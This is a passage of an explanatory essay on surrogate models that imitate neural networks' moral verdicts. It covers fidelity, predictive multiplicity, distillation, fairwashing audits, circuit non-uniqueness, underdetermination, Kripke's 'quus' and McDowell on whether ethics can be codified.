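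The measures of predictive multiplicity apply to surrogates once the network's outputs replace the human labels. A surrogate's error is then the share of cases on which it disagrees with the network, or one minus its fidelity. The near-optimal set contains every surrogate of a given kind, such as trees with at most 15 branching points, whose fidelity is within the tolerance of the best one's. The definitions of ambiguity and discrepancy stay the same, as does the ceiling on conflict, so two surrogates that are each 95% faithful can conflict on at most 10% of cases.

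Some of the usual causes of conflict matter less here. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same case, so its outputs contain no noise if the surrogate uses the same features. Rare cases are also less of a problem, because a developer can generate more of them and run the network on each, as Trepan does. But a short tree or rule list may still be too simple to reproduce the network, and many different ones may come equally close.

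### Equally faithful surrogates in conflict

Suppose there are two possible verdicts and two equally faithful surrogates. Where the surrogates give the same verdict, both match the network or both miss it, so they must also match it equally often where they differ. Exactly one of them matches the network in each of those cases, so each matches it in half of them, just as each kidney rule matched the panel in half of the cases where the rules differed. Fidelity therefore gives no reason to trust one surrogate over the other when they differ.

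A small lead in fidelity helps only a little. If the surrogates have fidelities $F_A$ and $F_B$ and conflict on a share $c$ of cases, the share of those conflicts on which A matches the network is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{F_A - F_B}{2c}$$

If surrogate A matches the network on 95% of cases, surrogate B matches it on 94%, and the two disagree on 5%, then A matches the network in 60% of their disagreements. To find out which surrogate matches the network on a particular case, a developer has to run the network on that case.

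### How low can fidelity be on hard cases?

Overall fidelity says little about a small group of cases. A surrogate with fidelity $F$ misses the network on a share $1 - F$ of all cases. If a share $q$ of cases are hard, the worst possibility is that every miss falls on a hard case. Fidelity on the hard cases can then be as low as

$$1 - \frac{1 - F}{q}$$

or zero if that is negative.

| Overall fidelity | 5% of cases are hard | 10% are hard | 20% are hard |
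|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The simple additive rule that Goel and colleagues built from their moral network's choices agreed with the network on 92.1% of scenarios. If a tenth of the scenarios were hard, the rule could have reached that figure while agreeing with the network on only 21% of the hard ones, provided it agreed on all the rest.

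These are lower limits, and there is some reason to expect a surrogate to miss more often on hard cases than on easy ones. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trained networks so that small trees could imitate them, and the trees reached an average fidelity of 89%. The paper treats the remaining disagreement as desirable, because the network can use more complicated patterns on difficult examples. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, similarly found that linear surrogates for networks that predict numbers could be highly faithful and still miss what made the network more accurate than simpler models. Several of these surrogates predicted the data worse than linear models trained on it directly.

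However, informed people sometimes agree on examples that are hard to predict. The two Moral Machine models disagreed most over people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally, where a clear majority of participants agreed. A developer would need to check whether a surrogate's misses fall on the morally hard cases.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a network gives moral verdicts on 1,000 cases, of which 100 are hard. Two surrogates are each 95% faithful, so each differs from the network on 50 cases, and they conflict with each other on every hard case. In each conflict, one surrogate must differ from the network. The surrogates differ from it only 100 times in total, so all of those differences must be on the 100 hard cases.

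| Cases | Number | A matches the network | B matches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Hard, half on which A matches | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Hard, half on which B matches | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Each surrogate matches the network on every easy case and on half of the hard ones, which is no better than chance. Surrogates with 95% fidelity cannot disagree with each other more than this. At 96%, they would have only 80 misses between them, so they would have to agree on at least 20 hard cases.

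A rule could reach 95% agreement here without any information about the network. Suppose the network gives the verdict that nearly everyone would give on each easy case. A person who had never seen its outputs could write a rule that gives the same verdicts on those cases and tosses a coin on the rest. On average, this rule would match the network on 950 cases.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that accurate models agree a good deal even when neither was trained to imitate the other. As a check, they use the same method to train a second imitator on another, independently trained network, then measure how well it matches the first network. If it matches about as well as the first network's own imitator, the match comes from general accuracy, and neither imitator has captured anything particular to that network.

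A simpler precaution is to report fidelity on hard cases separately. A sample of 100 hard cases estimates fidelity to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 50% from 95%. The developer needs several people's answers to each case to identify the hard ones, but nobody has to decide which answer is morally right.

### Twenty surrogates that miss different cases

High ambiguity doesn't always mean a surrogate is a poor guide to hard cases. Suppose 20 surrogates each disagree with the network on a different 50 of the 1,000 cases. Each surrogate is 95% faithful, but together their disagreements cover all 1,000 cases. With the network as the baseline, ambiguity is therefore 100%, while discrepancy is only 5% because no surrogate reverses more than 50 verdicts. If one of the surrogates is the baseline instead, ambiguity is still 100% and discrepancy is 10%.

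On every case, hard or easy, 19 of the 20 surrogates match the network, so a surrogate picked at random has a 95% chance of matching it and a majority vote always does. In the earlier example, the two surrogates had an ambiguity of only 10% between them, but neither was useful as a guide to the hard cases.

### Conflict among copied networks

The most direct measurements come from *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, a June 2026 study of networks that imitate other networks. For each dataset, the researchers trained one target network and used each of two methods to make a copy with the same design. They applied dropout to each copy to produce thousands of variants. Three of the tasks used US census records. The table shows the results when dropout removed at most 3% of the weights, and its fidelity figures combine both methods.

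| Task | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | mostly above 85% | 20% to 74% | 8% to 10% |
| Employment | about 94% or higher | 28% to 65% | 4% to 5% |
| Moving home | about 94% or higher | 40% to 100% | close to 0% |

The results for the moving-home task resemble those for the 20 surrogates. Almost no variant changed many verdicts, but there were 5,000 variants at each level of dropout. If each variant had reversed a different one of 5,000 verdicts, ambiguity would have been 100% and discrepancy 0.02%. The income task is more worrying, because a single variant could reverse up to a tenth of the copy's verdicts.

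Fidelity was also a poor indicator of growing conflict. In networks that classified financial news as positive or negative, ambiguity rose from 14% to 87% as the researchers increased dropout from 1% to 10%, but one copy's variants stayed between 92% and 93% faithful. On chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96% while ambiguity rose from about 30% to more than 70%.

All the variants for each task and method came from a single copy, so they probably miss surrogates that work very differently, and the researchers call their results conservative for this reason. Apicella and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights differed more in which features influenced their predictions than networks trained with different random dropout. This is indirect evidence that retraining the copy from new starting weights might reveal more conflict.

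However, a verdict counts as reversed in the high ambiguity figures even if only one variant in 5,000 reversed it. The study doesn't separate hard cases from easy ones, and its surrogates are neural networks, which can't be read as rules. *Approximation Trees* (2018) raises a similar concern about readable surrogates. Decision trees are so sensitive to their training data that a surrogate's rule may depend more on the cases used to build it than on the network.

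### Why networks don't copy each other perfectly

Conflict would disappear if every surrogate matched the network exactly. Research on distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", shows how hard this can be. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same design as the teacher, so a perfect match was possible. On images of handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test cases, given enough examples. On photographs sorted into 100 categories, a larger student matched its teacher far less often, even with extra artificial images.

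They considered two main explanations. The examples might not contain enough information to distinguish faithful students from unfaithful ones, so the student would match the teacher on those examples but not on new ones. Or training might fail to find weights that match the teacher, so the student would differ from it even on the examples it had learned from. They found that training failures were a key cause, though the choice of examples also mattered. More examples would therefore not fully solve the problem.

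Students can also be more accurate because they are less faithful. A perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes, so a student can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it. When teacher and student had the same design, adding artificial photographs made the student more faithful but less accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate surrogate may therefore pick one that matches the network's predictions less closely.

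Later work confirms that imitation is usually incomplete. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on different fractions of the teacher's data. Students that agreed more with their teachers generally gained more accuracy from distillation, but agreement always stayed below 100%.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that small student language models gave the same final answers as a much larger teacher on 89.1% of one set of arithmetic problems and 94.5% of another. But students that solved more problems didn't reliably agree more with the teacher, and they often wrote out different steps from the teacher's.

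### Faithful surrogates that hide unfairness

If many surrogates are equally faithful, a company can pick the one that makes its network look best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call this "fairwashing". They imagined a company that must explain its model to people who complained about it. Their program searches for short rule lists that match the model's verdicts but treat two groups more equally than the model does.

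They tested it on a random forest that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The forest's rate of high-income predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. Among the rule lists that at least halved this gap, the most faithful one had a gap of 5.8 points and matched the forest's predictions for 90.8% of people. A reader who relied on that rule list to describe the forest would underestimate the forest's gap between men and women by more than half.

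A surrogate can halve the gap between two groups by changing only a few of the network's predictions. Suppose a network predicts a high income for 260 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate that changes 80 of the men's predictions to a low income reduces the gap to 8 points, but still matches the network on 1,920 of the 2,000 people, a fidelity of 96%.

The same program could also produce explanations for individual predictions. For each of 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to have low incomes, it found a rule list that made the same prediction for her and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her. Matching the model's prediction on one case is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate describes how the model treats similar cases.

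Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the experiments to four datasets, several types of model and four measures of fairness. They built logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the original models. Fidelity was still above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit card default. Fidelity was similar for people whose cases hadn't been used to build the surrogates, so testing a surrogate on new people would rarely expose the manipulation.

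Some of these surrogates matched other models almost as well as the one they were built to imitate. A logistic regression that was 95% faithful to a neural network was 93% to 95% faithful to three models of other types. A surrogate that matches all four this closely is poor evidence about anything that distinguishes the neural network from the other three.

Aïvodji and colleagues attribute fairwashing to multiplicity, because the set of highly faithful surrogates contains both fair and unfair ones. They recommend measuring the range of unfairness across the set. A wide range shows that the choice of surrogate can greatly change how fair the network appears. An auditor could do the same for a moral principle by checking, for example, how much the weight on drinking varies across equally faithful surrogates.

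Another test is to compare fidelity between groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a large difference can be a sign of fairwashing, though any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. In the example with 2,000 people, the surrogate is 92% faithful for men and 100% faithful for women, which should make an auditor suspicious. But a company could also halve the gap in high-income verdicts between men and women by changing 40 men's verdicts to a low income and 40 women's to a high one. Fidelity would then be 96% for both groups, so the test would not detect the changes.

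### Does a more complex surrogate help?

A longer rule list or deeper tree can follow a network more closely, but people find it harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this trade-off as a search for the surrogate that minimizes the sum of infidelity and a complexity penalty, which is much like the leaf penalty in TreeFARMS. A smaller penalty allows more complex surrogates.

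Whether this reduces conflict depends on what the developer requires of a surrogate. If the developer requires a fixed level of fidelity, such as 95%, allowing more complex surrogates can increase conflict but never reduce it, as with any larger class of models. It also gives someone who wants to fairwash a network more surrogates to choose from.

Surrogates can conflict on fewer cases if the developer raises the fidelity requirement as better surrogates become available. In the table, a surrogate's fidelity must be within one percentage point of the best surrogate's, the best surrogate is the baseline, and 10% of cases are assumed to be hard.

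| Best surrogate's fidelity | Highest possible discrepancy | Lowest possible fidelity on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11% | 40% |
| 99% | 3% | 80% |
| 100% | 1% | 90% |

Ambiguity has no such limit and could still reach 100% in every row.

A more complex surrogate isn't always more faithful. In the fairwashing experiments of 2019, more complex rule lists were more faithful on the cases used to build them. But *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured tree surrogates on new cases and found that fidelity peaked at a shallow depth, then fell as deeper trees fit accidental patterns in the training cases. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) greatly reduced this overfitting in larger trees by choosing extra cases on which to run the original model.

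A surrogate can sometimes match its model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a way to turn any random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same verdict on every possible input. All such trees for the same forest therefore agree with one another. However, even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large forest. The smallest exact tree may also be far too big to read.

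Another option is to keep the surrogate simple but train it to imitate the network only on cases similar to the one in question. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows on small artificial datasets that narrowing the range of cases can make a surrogate more faithful without making it more complex. But the developer has to choose how similar the cases must be, and this choice can change the explanation. In one example, a feature counted in favor of a verdict when the surrogate covered a wide range of cases and against it when the range was narrower.

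A local surrogate can also be unfaithful. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested linear models and ordinary decision trees as local surrogates for increasingly deep networks. It measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the network's average output. For networks with three or more hidden layers, $R^2$ often fell below 0.2.

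Conflicting surrogates disagree about the verdict as well as the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between explanations of the same verdict. The researchers used SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and ran it repeatedly on the same network and the same rejected loan application. One run gave the most weight to the size of the loan, its length and the applicant's other credit, and another to her savings, checking account and credit history.

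For small trees, a developer could measure the whole range of conflict. The 2026 survey of combinatorial optimization notes that exact methods for finding the best tree also work when a network's outputs replace the labels. The same substitution should let TreeFARMS list every near-optimal surrogate tree. The developer could then count how many of these trees match the network on each hard case, and choose one that is faithful on those cases as well as overall.

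## Can one surrogate's verdict be called the network's judgment?

Suppose the hospital uses a neural network to choose between two kidney patients at a time, and a developer builds two short decision trees that each match it on 95% of cases. For the eleventh pair, tree A picks the 35-year-old and tree B picks the 60-year-old. If the developer had built only one tree, the hospital might have reported that tree's choice as the network's.

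### The skeptical argument

A skeptic could object to this as follows:

1. Trees A and B are equally faithful to the network overall.
2. They give opposite verdicts on a hard case.
3. At most one of them matches the network on that case.
4. Overall fidelity doesn't show which one, because equally faithful surrogates each match the network in half of their conflicts.
5. Nobody should call a verdict the network's without a reason to think the network would give it.
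6. So if overall fidelity is the only evidence, nobody should call either tree's verdict the network's.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to people who have no other evidence. If the developer had 20 equally faithful trees and 19 of them picked the 60-year-old, that would be some evidence about the network, though weak if the trees tend to make the same mistakes.

"Judgment" is also ambiguous. It could mean the network's verdict on this pair, the verdicts it would give on other pairs, or the rule that produces them all. Evidence for one may not support the others.

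### Asking the network

The developer can check which tree is right by running the network on the eleventh pair. If it picks the 60-year-old, tree B is right about this case and tree A is wrong. If the network is a language model, the developer also has to specify the prompt's wording and the reasoning mode, because changing either can change the verdict.

One run doesn't reveal the network's rule. Suppose the network receives ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the developer has run it on 1,000 of them. Each of the other 24 could go either way, so the number of complete sets of verdicts that fit the record is

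$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

For any one of the 24 cases, each verdict appears in exactly half of these sets. The record therefore gives no evidence about the next case unless the developer assumes some rules are more plausible than others.

Here the developer could run the network on the remaining 24 cases. Even 20 features would give only about a million cases, which a computer could get through. But when the inputs are written descriptions of moral dilemmas, the developer can test any one of them but could never test them all.

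### Underdetermination of theory by evidence

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it isn't enough to show which of several theories to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can tell from the total that the person didn't buy six oranges, but not how many oranges they did buy.

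Underdetermination is transient if more evidence would settle the matter and permanent if no possible evidence would. The conflict between trees A and B is transient, because running the network once on the disputed case would settle it. But two trees that apply the same tests in a different order may agree on every possible case, and then no verdict from the network could show which tree is closer to its procedure. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a similar example from physics. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could show which is true.

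Programs such as TreeFARMS can list thousands of rival surrogates. This makes it hard to defend a single surrogate the way many philosophers defend scientific theories, by arguing that scientists can ignore rivals nobody has produced. Philip Kitcher, for instance, asks to see a rival before he doubts the theory he has.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that theories with the same predictions can still differ in how well other knowledge supports them. For example, a surrogate that relies on a patient's zip code is a poor account of a network that never receives zip codes, however well their verdicts match. They also point out that new instruments change what people can observe. A developer can look inside a network, and so may be able to test two accounts against each other even if both predict the same verdict in every case.

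### A surrogate as a scientific theory

Van Fraassen draws a different lesson from underdetermination. His view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning everything they imply about observable things is true. Scientists can accept such a theory without believing its claims about things they can't observe.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this view to surrogates in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026). They require a surrogate to match the network on every recorded case, although most developers would tolerate some errors. Whoever maintains the surrogate must revise it whenever a new case contradicts it and document how. Müller and colleagues don't claim that the surrogate's rules are the network's real reasoning.

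They tried this on a network that sorts abalone, a type of sea snail, into three classes by age. Their surrogate is a set of boxes, each of which covers a range of values on up to three features and carries one verdict. If a new abalone falls outside every relevant box, the program stretches an existing box to include it or makes a new one. If it falls in a box with the wrong verdict, the program breaks up that box and reassigns its cases. After 4,177 abalone, 187 of which (4.5%) had required a revision, 20 boxes reproduced every recorded verdict.

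Suppose the developer revised trees A and B in this way until both matched every recorded pair. Until someone ran the network on the eleventh pair, both trees would be adequate by Müller and colleagues' standard, and Müller and colleagues would let the hospital choose the more useful one, such as the shorter. Its usefulness would justify using that tree but wouldn't be evidence that the network shares its verdict.

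Van Fraassen's own standard is stricter, because it covers observable events that nobody has observed yet. The network's verdict on the eleventh pair is one of these, so at most one of the two trees is adequate in his sense, and the record doesn't show which. Some of his critics make a similar argument about science in general, that if rival theories are a reason not to believe in unobservable things, they are also a reason not to believe that a theory will fit future observations.

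Müller and colleagues reduce the number of rival surrogates by recording the network's verdict on each abalone together with scores for how much each feature influenced the network. They use the scores to decide which features a box may use. But calculating the scores for a new abalone requires running the network on 5,000 altered copies of it, and anyone who can do that can also get the network's own verdict. Their surrogate therefore records what the network has done, but it can't replace a network that nobody can run.

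### Preferring the simplest surrogate

A developer could break the tie between the trees by choosing the shorter one, which is easier to read, but its length doesn't make it more likely to match the network. Scientists often prefer simple theories, and W. V. O. Quine listed simplicity among the virtues that guide people when they revise their beliefs. But he called these virtues pragmatic, as do Müller and colleagues.

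Simplicity counts as evidence only if there is some reason to think the network's behavior is simple. The developer kept the trees short so that people could read them, but nobody trained the network with that aim. The two Moral Machine models were almost equally accurate, yet anyone who took the simpler one as a description of the network would have been wrong about whether the network favored a person crossing illegally over an animal crossing legally.

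A tree's simplicity also depends on which features the data include. If "heavy drinker" is a feature, a tree needs only one question to check it, but it may need several if the data instead record the amount and frequency of drinking and the patient's weight. Recording the data differently could therefore change which tree is shorter without any change to the network.

Simplicity may still be useful. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that virtues such as simplicity can help resolve actual cases of underdetermination in science. A developer would have a reason to trust the shorter of two equally faithful trees if studies of many networks showed that, when such trees conflict, the shorter one usually gives the network's verdict. The studies would have to include hard cases, since a network may treat those in a more complicated way than the rest.

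### Keeping only what good surrogates share

A more cautious developer could attribute a verdict to the network only when all good surrogates agree on it. But which verdicts they agree on depends on which surrogates count as good.

Suppose a network gives a positive verdict when exactly one of two features is present, as in the earlier example with 100 cases, but the four kinds of case are no longer equally common. The surrogates are linear classifiers.

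| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Cases | Network | Best linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 30 | − | − |
| no | yes | 30 | + | + |
| yes | no | 30 | + | + |
| yes | yes | 10 | − | + (wrong) |

No linear classifier can match all four rows, so the best one misclassifies the smallest group and reaches a fidelity of 90%. Any other way a linear classifier can label the rows has a fidelity of 70% or less. At a tolerance below 20 percentage points, all the good linear surrogates therefore agree on every case, including the ten they all get wrong. At a tolerance of 20 points, the set also includes classifiers that misclassify one of the larger groups instead, so for every case, at least one surrogate disagrees with the others.

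Changing the model class has just as large an effect. Small decision trees can match all four rows, so the most faithful surrogates of that kind would agree on everything and be right.

The same difficulty arises when the developer looks for shared principles instead of shared verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that there is no general guarantee that a theory has a version that keeps only what the rivals have in common, which someone might look for in reply to van Fraassen's example from Newton. Good surrogates could all count drinking against a patient but give it different weights, and the verdict on the eleventh pair depends on the weight.

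Agreement among surrogates is still worth reporting if the report names the class of surrogates and the fidelity tolerance. For example, it may well be true that every tree with at most 15 branching points and at least 94% fidelity picks the 60-year-old. But that claim is about the trees, and only running the network can show whether it does the same.

### Looking inside the network

A surrogate that matches a network's verdicts may still not explain the network. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) argues that an explanation drawn from a surrogate applies to the original model only if there is a formal link between the two, such as a similarity of structure. Researchers can look for such a link through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations. They often search for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce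 some behavior.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this search leads to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the rule in the table above, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. Each of these had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. Even when they chose the simplest explanation, more than one qualified.

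Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several rules at once, perhaps because that left fewer of its parts unused. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if other explanations would do as well. That is a reasonable standard for an engineer, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to say which principle the network applied.

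Researchers can still establish some claims about a network's workings without finding a unique explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many experiments a given claim needs. Let $D^*$ be the amount of information that an average trial provides, under the best design, for telling the real mechanism apart from the closest one that would make the claim false. To certify the claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, the average number of trials must be at least

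$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

If $\alpha$ is 5% and $D^*$ is 0.1, this comes to about 30 trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs, one that feeds signals back into itself and one that only passes them forward. Tests of inputs and outputs alone could never tell them apart, because $D^*$ was zero. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Laudan and Leplin describe this kind of change in what is observable.

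He and colleagues also certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. This doesn't contradict the 85 circuits in the tiny network, because a typical claim was that some set of at most two or three components carries the answer, which can be true of several sets at once.

It matters less that circuits aren't unique if the alternatives do the same job, and two other studies from 2026 disagree about whether they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits made of different parts could be functionally interchangeable, much like decision trees that apply the same tests in a different order. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable.

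Examining a network's internals may help least in hard cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If networks also tend to be unsure about hard moral cases, there will probably be several competing accounts of how the network reached its verdict on the eleventh pair.

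### Kripke's "quus"

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt about whether any facts could show which rule someone is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

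$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits both "plus" and "quus". As surrogates, both are 100% faithful to your record, but they give different answers on a new case.

Kripke gives three objections to the natural answer that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. First, people have no disposition to add numbers too large for their brains to handle, so their dispositions fit many operations. Second, people make systematic mistakes. If a woman who forgets to carry always answers 28 to 19 + 19, then under a theory based on dispositions, she means some other operation and her answer is right. Third, a rule determines what someone should answer, but a disposition shows only what she would answer.

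These objections affect claims about the network's rule, but not the claim that the network picks the 60-year-old. That claim is only about what the network is disposed to do. Suppose the network picks the lighter drinker in every recorded pair except those in which the lighter drinker is over 75. It might be following the rule "choose the lighter drinker unless that patient is over 75", or it might be following "choose the lighter drinker" and making mistakes about patients over 75. A complete account of its internal calculations would fit both descriptions, because it would explain how the network produces each verdict without showing which verdicts are mistakes.

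*Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) makes the related point that an observer can state a rule that fits a person's behavior without knowing whether the rule guides her. In its example, a person who is silent in a cemetery may be following a rule about respect for the dead, or she may have a sore throat.

If a network's output could be a misapplication of the network's own rule, someone could defend a surrogate against any mismatch by saying that the surrogate shows the network's real judgment and the output was a slip. Nothing could then count as evidence against the surrogate. Measuring fidelity avoids this by treating every mismatch as the surrogate's error. So "the network's judgment" should mean the network's output if people are to be able to check it.

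Kripke's own solution is that a speaker counts as meaning plus if her answers agree with her community's often enough, especially on simple sums. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) doubt that this helps with language models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model is only tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed list of past judgments. They also report a real case that resembles quus. Models that had learned addition were almost always right about numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. "It adds the numbers" would have been a nearly perfect surrogate until someone tried longer numbers. They reviewed six remedies, and many let models handle a wider range of lengths, but none removed the collapse.

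### Unknown verdicts and verdicts that don't exist

Kripke's skeptic claims that there is no fact about what people meant, not that they are unable to find it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that she allows them perfect memory and flawless arithmetic.

The conflict between trees A and B does not support a claim of that kind about the network's verdict. The skeptic draws her conclusion after considering every fact that might settle the matter, but a developer who compares two trees has left out the most relevant fact, the network's output. Whether a single verdict exists depends on the network and on how people use it.

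| Situation | Is there a single verdict? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The network always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody has run it on this case | yes | run it once |
| Someone has deleted the network | there was one | probably impossible |
| The network picks its answer at random, with a 55% chance of one verdict | no, only a probability | many runs can estimate the probability |
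| The answer changes with the wording | only for each wording | run it on each wording |

When the network picks its answer at random with 55 to 45 odds, even the best surrogate that gives a single verdict will match only 55% of runs. The developer can report which verdict is more common, but estimating its share to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 runs. Calling the more common verdict "the network's verdict" would hide that the next run might well give the other one.

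A network may also have no verdict on the question people are asking. Suppose two patients have the same age, drinking habits and number of dependents, but one once donated a kidney to a stranger. If past donation isn't among the network's features, the network processes both patients identically. It therefore has no verdict on whether past donors deserve priority, and a surrogate can't supply one.

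### One network among many

Suppose the developer runs the network on the eleventh pair and it picks the 35-year-old, as tree A did. The network is itself one of many the hospital could have trained. Say 100 networks are equally accurate, and 40 of them, including this one, pick the 35-year-old, while the other 60 pick the 60-year-old.

This weakens the case for following the network's verdict, because the hospital can't say that accuracy led it to choose this network over one of the 60. It doesn't change what the network picked, just as a ruling still belongs to the judge who made it even if most judges would have ruled the other way. Tree B's agreement with most of the other networks doesn't make it right about this one.

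The same applies to the network's inner workings. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They found similar differences between language models trained in the same way from different random seeds. So even a perfect account of how one network reaches its verdicts may not fit another.

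Treating the rule as the panel's own would be a further step, and Breiman's warning about conclusions drawn from a single model applies here too. Tree B gives less weight to age than to drinking. The hospital would need two separate pieces of evidence to conclude from this that the panel does the same: evidence that tree B describes the network, and evidence that the network describes the panel.

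### Can ethics be codified?

In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", the philosopher John McDowell argued that ethics can't be codified. However carefully someone wrote out a good person's moral outlook as general principles, applying them mechanically would eventually give a verdict that the good person could see was wrong. McDowell thinks such a person recognizes what a situation requires rather than deducing it from a formula.

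Even if thousands of different surrogate rules fit a network's moral verdicts about equally well, that doesn't imply McDowell's claim that every code eventually fails. Anyone's past sums, for example, fit quus as well as plus, yet a few lines are enough to state how to add any two numbers.

The failures of surrogates don't prove the thesis either. A network is already a mechanical procedure, and its weights are a complete code for its verdicts, though not one that people can read. If no short tree reproduces those verdicts, that shows the limits of short trees. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which also draws on Wittgenstein, argues that trying to understand networks through rules is nonsensical. That may be reasonable for rules that people could state and use, but every step of the network's arithmetic follows a rule.

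A network that matched people's moral verdicts very closely might not refute McDowell, even if its weights could be called a code for ethics. It would have matched only the tested cases, and he could reply that it would fail on later ones. The labels would also usually record what most people chose, which may not be what a good person would choose. McDowell was arguing against principles that a person could state and then apply, so millions of unreadable weights may not be the kind of code he meant.

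McDowell uses the rule-following puzzle for a more modest purpose, which is to answer the view that moral judgment can't be rational unless a formula lies behind it. He argues that even continuing a series of numbers correctly depends on shared human responses, which no formula can guarantee. His argument gets some support from the fact that many rules fit the same record. If a finite record doesn't single out one rule even in arithmetic, its failure to do so in ethics doesn't show that moral judgment is arbitrary.

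A test of whether ethics can be codified would have to study people instead of networks. Researchers could write a code for the verdicts of someone whose moral judgment others trust, revise it whenever it failed on a new case, as Müller and colleagues do with their surrogate, and count the revisions. McDowell's thesis would look less plausible if revisions became rare over thousands of varied cases, and more plausible if they continued at the same rate. But it would often be hard to tell whether the code had failed or the person had changed her mind, and only a failure of the code would support his thesis.
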